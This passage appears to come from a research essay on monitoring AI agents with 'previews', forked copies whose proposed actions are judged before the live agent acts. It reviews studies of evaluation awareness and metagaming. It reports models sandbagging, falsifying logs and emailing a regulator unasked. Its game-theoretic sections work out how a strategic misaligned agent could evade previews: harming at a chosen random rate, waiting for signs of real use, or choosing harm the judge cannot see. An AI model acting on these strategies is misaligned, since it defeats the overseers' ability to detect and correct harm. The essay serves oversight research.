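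A model may have registered that it is being tested even if it doesn't say so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference between the model's internal states for the two prompts across all pairs, and used the resulting direction as a detector.

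At its best layer, the detector separated real chats from honesty-test questions with a score above 0.7 in every model, where 0.5 is chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The detector's reading for a prompt also barely predicted whether the answer would show such awareness, with correlations below 0.19. A monitor that searches the copies' reasoning for words like "test" could therefore miss a cue that the model has registered.

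Unprompted reasoning about oversight can also become more common during training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracked part of the o3 model's training, before any safety training. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards or oversight outside the scenario the model is in. The share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming also rose in more recent training runs.

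The same study found metagaming in real use, which manual review confirmed in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. In the confirmed cases, the model never showed that it knew it was in real use. This is the general suspicion that affects copies and live agents equally. It is rare in these samples but could be more common in agents that have read many refusals.

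### Does suspicion change what a model does?

The evidence on behaviour is weaker because it is hard to change a model's suspicion without changing anything else. In the GPT-5.2 study, a grader rated from 0 to 100 how much reasoning about oversight had affected the model's decisions. The average was 0.08 for real conversations and 0.05 for resampled ones, but 50.5 and 72.7 for the two groups of alignment tests.

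The first two averages are low mainly because such reasoning is rare. If conversations without it scored zero, those with it averaged about 66 in both groups. Suspicion may therefore matter a lot when it occurs, and about equally in copies and live conversations. But these ratings come from a model reading another model's reasoning, and that reasoning may not reflect what caused the decision.

In its metagaming study, OpenAI compared a version of o3 from late in training with the finished model. In one test, the model could deliberately answer badly to avoid losing some of its abilities. Metagaming rose from 23.5% of samples in the earlier version to 54.5% in the finished model, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another test, where the model could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Metagaming and misaligned actions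 moved together in both tests, but the further training had also changed much else about the model. The researchers also can't tell whether metagaming fell in the second test because the model stopped reasoning about oversight or just stopped writing that reasoning down.

Making a test more realistic doesn't have a consistent effect on behaviour either. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used extra computation to make audits more realistic, scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. The more realistic audits also contained different requests, which were subtler and built up more gradually, so the higher scores may not mean that the three models had been behaving well because they recognized the test. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the original audits was drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the new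 audits didn't create the situations that triggered it. The researchers believe that current models rarely behave well just because they recognize a test.

Heidari and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on four of their models, leaving the input alone and changing the internal signal. They added the direction they had found to each model's internal states while it was writing. Pushing towards "evaluation" made the models mention tests more. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average rose by at most about 0.7 for one model and 0.2 for another. The signal can therefore cause a model to talk about being tested, but the researchers didn't measure whether it also made the models behave more safely. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar interventions did change safety-relevant behaviour. Suspicion can therefore affect actions, but nobody has measured how much it would do so in a preview.

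### Asking for a decision instead of an action

A monitor could give the copy the strongest possible cue that it is being previewed by telling it that it is only being asked what it would do. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *SameFact*. They wrote 300 pairs of situations in which an agent is about to take a particular action. Each pair is identical except for one fact that makes the action safe or unsafe. For example, a transfer rule either allows or forbids sending a file to a certain recipient.

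For each of six models, they measured how much that fact mattered:

sensitivity = P(takes the action | safe) − P(takes the action | unsafe)

A score of 100 percentage points means the model always takes the action when it is safe and never when it is unsafe. A score of zero means the fact makes no difference. When the researchers asked for a verdict instead, they used the corresponding difference in how often the model answered "block".

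| Model | Asked for a safety verdict | Told that nothing will run | Simply continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 49.2 | 42.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 35.1 | 38.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 | 25.0 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 32.8 | 9.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 25.7 | 3.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 40.9 | 40.6 |

The last two columns are the best comparison for a preview. In both, the model could take the proposed action, choose another or stop. The only difference was a notice that its response was for the record, no tool would run and there would be no further turn. The notice raised sensitivity by about 23 points for DeepSeek and GLM and by 7 for Qwen and Gemma. It made almost no difference for MiniMax and lowered Mistral's score by 3.

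Chen and colleagues report a more uniform result, with increases of 8.4 to 29.3 points for all six models. Each increase is an average of this comparison and a second one, in which the model could only take the proposed action or stop. A preview has to leave the agent free to choose any action, so these averages probably overstate how consistently a notice would affect it.

For some models, including the notice in a preview could make it greatly understate how often the agent does harm. In a separate run without the notice, DeepSeek took the proposed action in all of the safe cases and 89.2% of the unsafe ones. If it also took nearly every safe action after reading the notice, its sensitivity of 32.8 points means that it took only about 67% of the unsafe ones.

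The researchers told the model in every version that it was working in a mock sandbox, so even the last column doesn't show how a model acts when it believes its actions are real. The model also had to respond to an action the researchers gave it, whereas a live agent comes up with its own. The effect also need not involve suspicion, since a request for a decision may simply lead the model to treat the situation as a question about safety.

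A monitor should therefore let the copy produce an ordinary tool call and intercept it outside the model, rather than ask the copy what it would do. If the copy must be given a notice, the live agent should receive the same one, so that the preview samples the policy the agent will follow. A notice that nothing will run would be false for the live agent, but both could truthfully be told that some proposed actions may not run. In a committed preview, that notice is true of every sample, because any of them might be the one the agent carries out.

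The results in the first column are also encouraging for monitors that use the agent's own model as the judge. When asked for a verdict, DeepSeek blocked 53.3% of the unsafe actions and GLM blocked 59.4%, although both took nearly all of those actions when they simply continued. Each wrongly blocked less than 1% of the safe actions. A judge that misses more than 40% of unsafe actions isn't good enough on its own, but it is much better than one that repeats all of the agent's mistakes.

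### The missing direct test

No published study seems to run forked copies alongside a live agent and check whether they act alike at the same step. OpenAI's comparison of real and resampled conversations comes closest, but it compares average rates. Similar awareness also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. In the same research programme, calculator hacking was far less common in resampled GPT-5.4 conversations than in live ones, apparently because of the software around the model.

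*Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) has part of the design needed to test whether a model acts differently in a replay. The researchers replayed recorded steps of an agent about 20 times each with the same commercial model, either keeping the agent's recorded analysis in the context or having the model write a new one. They then had a measure of how often the model chose each action in each context. But they wanted a standard for judging an inexpensive imitation of the agent, and didn't set out to test whether replaying a step changes the model's behavior.

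Researchers could test directly whether the copies act like the live agent. At each of many steps, they would record the live agent's action, sample one action from each of ten copies given the same context, and shuffle the eleven actions. If the copies are faithful, they are interchangeable with the live agent, so nobody should be able to pick out its action more than one time in eleven on average. The researchers would also compare the expected number of deletions with the actual number. If the copies' deletion rates over 1,000 steps added up to 100 expected deletions, the live agent should delete data about 100 times, give or take 20.

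Testing a known cue is easier, because it doesn't need a live agent. A developer can take one saved context, add the cue to half the copies and compare the two groups. If the cue lowered the harm rate from 10% to 2%, about 140 samples in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This test can't find cues the developer doesn't know about, so it would complement the comparison with the live agent.

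## What can a preview show if the agent reasons about being previewed?

An exact copy can't tell that it is a copy, but it may know that its monitor uses previews. An agent that preferred to do harm could then avoid harm in most runs, in case it is a copy, and do harm only occasionally. Game theorists study choices like this, where the best action depends on what someone else will do. They give each outcome a payoff, a number for how much the agent prefers it, and look for the policy with the highest expected payoff. The agent in these calculations is hypothetical, so the results describe a worst case, not the agents in use today.

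### One policy for every run

A player has imperfect recall if it forgets something it knew earlier in the game. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such games using information sets, groups of situations that the player can't tell apart. A strategy must use the same action probabilities in every situation within an information set. Ten exact copies and the live agent have all read the same context, so they share an information set. In effect, they are one player who faces the same decision eleven times and each time doesn't know whether it has faced it before.

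Forgetting can give an agent a reason to act at random. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), a single player with perfect recall never does strictly better by randomizing, but a player with imperfect recall may. Suppose the monitor samples one copy of the disk-cleaning agent and lets the live agent act only if the copy was harmless. The agent's payoff is 1 if the live run deletes user data and 0 otherwise. If the agent always deletes, the monitor blocks the live run, and if it never deletes, its payoff is 0. If it deletes with probability p in each run, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)p, which peaks at 25% when p is one half.

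Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, show that testing an AI that can't tell tests from real use can screen out some misaligned systems and make the rest behave well much of the time to avoid detection. In the example with one copy, the monitor catches the agent half the time, and the agent deletes data half as often as it would without a preview. Chen and colleagues show that a developer who commits to a testing procedure in advance can make either effect as strong as desired by adding tests. Without that commitment, tests help only if the AI has imperfect recall.

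### The evaluation game

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to a coding assistant that might plant security holes in its code. The developer runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if the tests find no holes. Users then run the assistant 10,000 times. The developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to plant holes once released.

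If a misaligned assistant planted holes at a fixed rate of 1%, passing all 1,000 tests would cut the probability of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. A strategic assistant instead chooses the rate that benefits it most, based on what it can tell about its situation.

An assistant that always recognizes tests can write secure code in every test and insert a vulnerability in every real use. Passing the tests then gives the developer no information about how it will behave after release. A preview would fail in the same way if every copy received an obvious cue that it was being previewed.

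An assistant that never recognizes tests has to use one rate p for both. Let its payoff be 1 for each hole it plants after release, u for each secure piece of code it writes after release, and 0 if the developer doesn't release it. Its expected payoff is then

(1 − p)^1000 × [p + (1 − p)u] × 10,000

If u is zero, the best rate is p = 1/1,001. The assistant then passes all the tests with probability (1,000/1,001)^1,000, or 37%. If it passes, it plants about ten holes in 10,000 uses. The tests prevent most of the harm, but passing them is much weaker evidence than it was with the fixed rate. A pass lowers the probability that the assistant is misaligned only from 50% to 27%.

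The result is sensitive to u. For n tests, the best rate is

p = [1 − (n + 1)u] / [(n + 1)(1 − u)]

or zero if this is negative. With 1,000 tests, an assistant that values writing secure code even a thousandth as much as planting a hole does best by never planting one. But if it would rather stay unreleased than write secure code, u is negative, and it takes larger risks.

Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that sometimes sees conclusive evidence of whether it is in a test or in real use, and otherwise sees no evidence either way. Suppose a sign of real use appears in 1% of real uses and never in tests. The assistant can write secure code whenever the sign is absent, and so pass every test, but plant a security hole whenever the sign appears, which is about 100 times in 10,000 uses. Running 100,000 tests instead of 1,000 would not reveal this behavior.

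When u is zero, waiting for the sign is the best strategy if the sign appears in more than 1 in n + 1 real uses. Adding tests lowers that threshold, which makes waiting more attractive.

The opposite happens if tests often contain a sign that they are tests but real use never does, because the absence of a sign then suggests real use. If 95% of tests are recognizable and the developer runs only ten, the assistant does best by planting a hole whenever it sees no sign, and it passes all ten 60% of the time. Running more tests helps in this case. With 1,000 tests, the assistant does best by planting a hole only 2% of the time when it sees no sign.

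Previews have an advantage over tests written in advance, because exact copies read everything the live agent has just read, including any decisive sign that the situation is real. If the disk-cleaning agent gets a message that only a real user could have sent, all ten copies get it too. If the agent was waiting for such a message before misbehaving, the copies would therefore show the misbehavior.

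### Ten copies and one live step

An independent preview with ten copies is equivalent to ten tests followed by one real use. If the disk-cleaning agent gains nothing from harmless actions, its best strategy is to choose a harmful action with probability 1/11, or 9.1%. At that rate, at least one copy proposes a harmful action 61% of the time, and there is a 3.5% chance that all ten copies propose harmless actions but the live action is harmful. No other harm rate makes that chance higher, so the agent can't do better on a single step, however well it reasons. This limit applies only if the copies are exact and the judge recognizes harm.

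However, the monitor previews every step, and the live agent remembers the earlier steps. If the agent needs to do harm only once and the monitor ends the task at the first harmful sample, a harmless action has some value to the agent because it keeps the task going and gives the agent another chance later. In the formula for the best rate, u becomes the probability of succeeding at a later step.

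Calculated backwards from the last step, the agent's best possible chance of doing harm before the monitor stops it is 3.5% for a one-step task, 6.8% for five steps and 8.8% for fifty. It never exceeds 1/11, or 9.1%, however long the task. In a ten-step task, the harm rate that maximizes the agent's chance is only 1.6% at the first step and rises to 9.1% at the last. Clean previews early in a task are therefore especially weak evidence about a strategic agent's later steps.

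Tewolde and colleagues describe a related effect when a developer tests an agent in several kinds of situation. The agent may never misbehave in one kind, to preserve a chance of misbehaving in another. The disk-cleaning agent might leave old downloads alone if it expects to gain access to something it values more.

Previewing only some steps constrains the agent much less. If the monitor previews a random 5% of steps and the agent can't tell which ones, the agent maximizes its chance of causing harm at a given step by attempting it with probability 1, and it succeeds 95% of the time. Random previews may still help estimate an ordinary agent's harm rate, but a strategic agent requires another check on the steps that aren't previewed.

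The evaluation game leaves out the mistakes that ordinary agents make. In the game, an aligned assistant never plants a hole, so a single hole proves misalignment. But if one of ten real copies makes a deletion, a misleading folder name might be the cause. The monitor can still block the action, but the deletion alone doesn't show that the agent planned to do harm.

### Predicting the action or only its probability

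A prediction can reveal the exact action an agent will take, or only the probability of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Knowing these probabilities gives an opponent no advantage, but an opponent who can also predict the robot's random numbers knows its next move and wins every game.

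The difference also matters when two parties could both gain by cooperating. In the researchers' trust game, Alice can lend Bob $100,000, which a robot will invest on his behalf. The robot can cooperate, in which case Alice and Bob share a $40,000 profit, or it can steal the loan. The table shows Alice's payoff and then Bob's, in thousands of dollars.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot cheats |
|---|---|---|
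| Alice lends | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice lends, Bob does better with a robot that cheats. Alice expects this and walks out, so neither of them gains anything.

Suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot before she decides. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) shows that predicting the robot's exact action makes possible a better outcome for both her and Bob. Whenever Alice simulates a cheating robot, she walks out and Bob gets nothing. She simulates only some of the time, because Bob would cheat if she never did, and if he always sent a cooperative robot, she could save the fee.

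Alice and Bob can settle into an equilibrium, in which neither would gain by changing strategy alone. With these payoffs, Bob sends a cheating robot 2% of the time, while Alice simulates 80% of the time and otherwise lends without checking. On average, Alice gains $17,600 and Bob gains $20,000. In the 2023 version, which has higher stakes and a $7,000 fee, the robot cheats 7% of the time and Alice simulates five times in six.

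A lower fee wouldn't make Alice simulate more often in this equilibrium. If the fee fell to $1,000, Bob would cheat 1% of the time and Alice would still simulate 80% of the time. Her rate depends on what Bob could gain by cheating, which the fee doesn't change.

Cooperation breaks down if the simulation reveals only c, the robot's probability of cooperating. Alice gains from lending on average if

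20c − 100(1 − c) > 0

which means that c has to be above 100/120, or 83.3%. Bob can therefore send a robot that cheats almost 17% of the time, and Alice will still lend after simulating it. But at that rate her expected gain is close to zero, so she can't recover the $2,000 fee. She stops simulating, Bob goes back to a robot that always cheats, and Alice walks out.

A monitor faces a similar problem if it tolerates harm rates below some threshold. Suppose it stops the disk-cleaning agent only when at least two of ten copies delete user data. A strategic agent then gets the most harm through by doing harm about 15% of the time. Harm gets through 8.2% of the time, compared with 3.5% if the monitor stops at any harmful copy. Adding copies while still requiring 20% of them to be harmful doesn't solve this, because the monitor's estimate becomes more precise and the agent can stay just below the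 threshold, doing harm at almost 20% of steps.

The monitor can avoid the problem by judging the exact action, as it does in a committed preview or when it holds the live command for the judge to review. An independent preview makes predictions from several random samples, a case that Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues leave to future work.

### Changes that make probabilities useful

Knowing just the probabilities can help Alice if she has an option between full trust and walking out. Suppose she can choose a safer deal, in which she and Bob each gain $10,000 if the robot cooperates and she loses $25,000 to Bob if it cheats. The robot can't tell which deal she has chosen. She now prefers full trust only if c is above 75/85, or 88.2%.

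Bob gains much more from full trust, so he has a reason to keep c at 88.2%. At that rate, Alice expects to gain about $5,900 from lending, which is more than the fee. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends this robot, but 8% of the time he sends one that always cheats. Alice either simulates or takes the safer deal without checking. Both do better than they would if Alice walked out.

A monitor could create a similar middle option by letting the disk-cleaning agent work only on files that have a recent backup. This would discipline a strategic agent only if the agent values full access and cannot tell which kind of access it has. The backup limits the damage even if neither condition holds.

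Probabilities can also help when Alice and Bob must agree on one of several deals as well as trust each other. Alice can then learn from a simulation which deal Bob's robot will choose, so she may have a reason to pay for the simulation even if it doesn't show whether the robot will cheat.

Sometimes knowing only the probabilities is better than knowing the exact action. Suppose Bob has to protect his profits with a randomly generated password. If Alice could predict the exact password, she could take the money, so Bob would refuse to cooperate. If she knows only that every password is equally likely, his money stays safe. Similarly, a monitor that runs a same-seed copy of a password-generating agent would have to protect the copy's output as carefully as the agent's.

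### How well do current agents fit the model?

How close a strategic agent could get to the 3.5% limit depends on its aims, its knowledge of the monitor and its ability to act at random.

A copy has a reason to hold back only if it cares about what the live agent achieves, since nobody carries out the copy's own action. Exact copies should share the live agent's aims at that step. It is less clear that those aims stay the same from step to step, especially in an agent that learns in context.

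*The Confidence Game* (2026) provides some evidence that a model can act consistently on a stated aim. The researchers had a model estimate its payoffs from two possible signals before choosing one. In 2,746 cases where its estimates favoured one signal, it chose that signal 95.2% of the time, rising to 100% in the quarter of cases where the estimated payoffs differed most. The researchers didn't check in this test whether the estimates were correct. They also gave the model its objective in the prompt, so the result isn't evidence that it has lasting aims of its own.

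Other evidence suggests that strategic behaviour is less consistent. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) describes single decisions by language models as noisy and sensitive to prompt wording. That sensitivity would make it hard for an agent to follow one plan across many steps.

A strategic agent also needs to know how many copies the monitor samples and when it stops a step. The agent could learn some of this from earlier refusals, but a wrong guess would reduce its chance of success. If the monitor samples ten copies, an agent that expects two would choose a harm rate of one third, and the copies would catch it 98% of the time. An agent that expects 100 would choose a rate of about 1% and get harm past the monitor only 0.9% of the time. Models recognize many tests when asked, but they rarely mention being tested during ordinary use, so it is uncertain how often recognizing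 a test would affect their actions.

To reach a harm rate of 1/11, the agent must also be able to act with a chosen probability. Sampling makes its output random without giving it control over the odds. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models on a version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. Without help, the models played nearly the same way every time. Even when given a distribution to follow, they usually chose its more likely action. An agent with this weakness would almost never do harm if it aimed for a harm rate of 1/11.

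*Failure to Mix* (2025) similarly found that models could work out the correct mixed strategy but failed to carry it out. This limitation may not last. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), prompts made stronger models more random, while weaker ones tended to act predictably whatever the prompt. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports a prompting method that made a model's choices random enough for it to defend itself against a strong opponent at rock-paper-scissors.

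An external source of random numbers largely solved the problem in *Do Language Models Mix?*, although some models did not use it when their own prize was larger. Such a source would be less useful to an agent whose monitor previews every step, because once a tool returns a random number, that number is in the context that all the copies read. If the number leads the live agent to delete user data at the next step, the copies will probably do the same. Copies that start after the agent's reasoning also share any random choice it made there, which makes the preview more like a prediction of the exact action.

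The judge's ability to recognize harm matters most, because the 3.5% limit doesn't hold without it. Kovařík and colleagues' 2025 paper on testing adds a harmful action that the evaluator can't distinguish from a harmless one. This hidden harm benefits the agent less than open harm but more than good behavior, and carries no risk of detection, so a misaligned agent would never behave well.

If u now stands for the payoff from hidden harm, the formula for the best rate also shows when an agent would rely on it alone. With ten copies, the agent does best by always choosing hidden harm if it is worth at least 1/11 as much as open harm. With 100 copies, the threshold falls to 1/101. Adding copies can therefore push a strategic agent towards harm that the judge will never detect, so that every preview looks clean.

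*Friend or Foe* (2025) relies on limiting an AI's information and freedom to act instead of trying to detect misalignment through tests. A monitor could likewise remove the disk-cleaning agent's access to user folders, which would protect those folders even from commands that the judge misinterprets.

### Acting strategically without a plan

Current agents therefore seem to be poor matches for the ideal player in these games. Kovařík and colleagues nevertheless argue that developers should not wait for stronger evidence of strategic behaviour before addressing it, because it may be hard to detect when it first appears and defences take time to develop. They also argue that a system can act as if it were strategic without reasoning about its situation.

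Some weeds evolved to resemble crops because farmers removed the ones that looked different. In one experiment, researchers tried to prevent digital organisms from reproducing quickly by checking how fast they reproduced during test episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time.

Testing can have a similar effect on AI systems. Suppose a developer puts many versions of an agent through 1,000 tests and keeps only those that do no harm in any of them. A version with a harm rate of 1% passes 0.004% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.1% passes 37% of the time. If both kinds were equally common before testing, nearly all the survivors that could still do harm would have the lower rate. That 0.1% rate is close to the best one for a strategic assistant facing 1,000 tests, although none of these agents chose it.

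If a developer trains an agent on whether its previews were clean, the agent may learn to avoid harm or to cause harm that the judge doesn't recognize, since either would improve its score. An agent that learns in context might change in the same way during a single task, as the monitor approves some actions and refuses others. A developer can look for harm the judge missed by having a different judge, not used in training, review some of the approved actions.

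A more pessimistic objection is that a sufficiently capable system will always be able to tell tests from real use, so testing creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for this far from conclusive, although the lead author has some sympathy with it. The objection is weaker against a one-step preview with exact copies than against a longer one with simulated responses.
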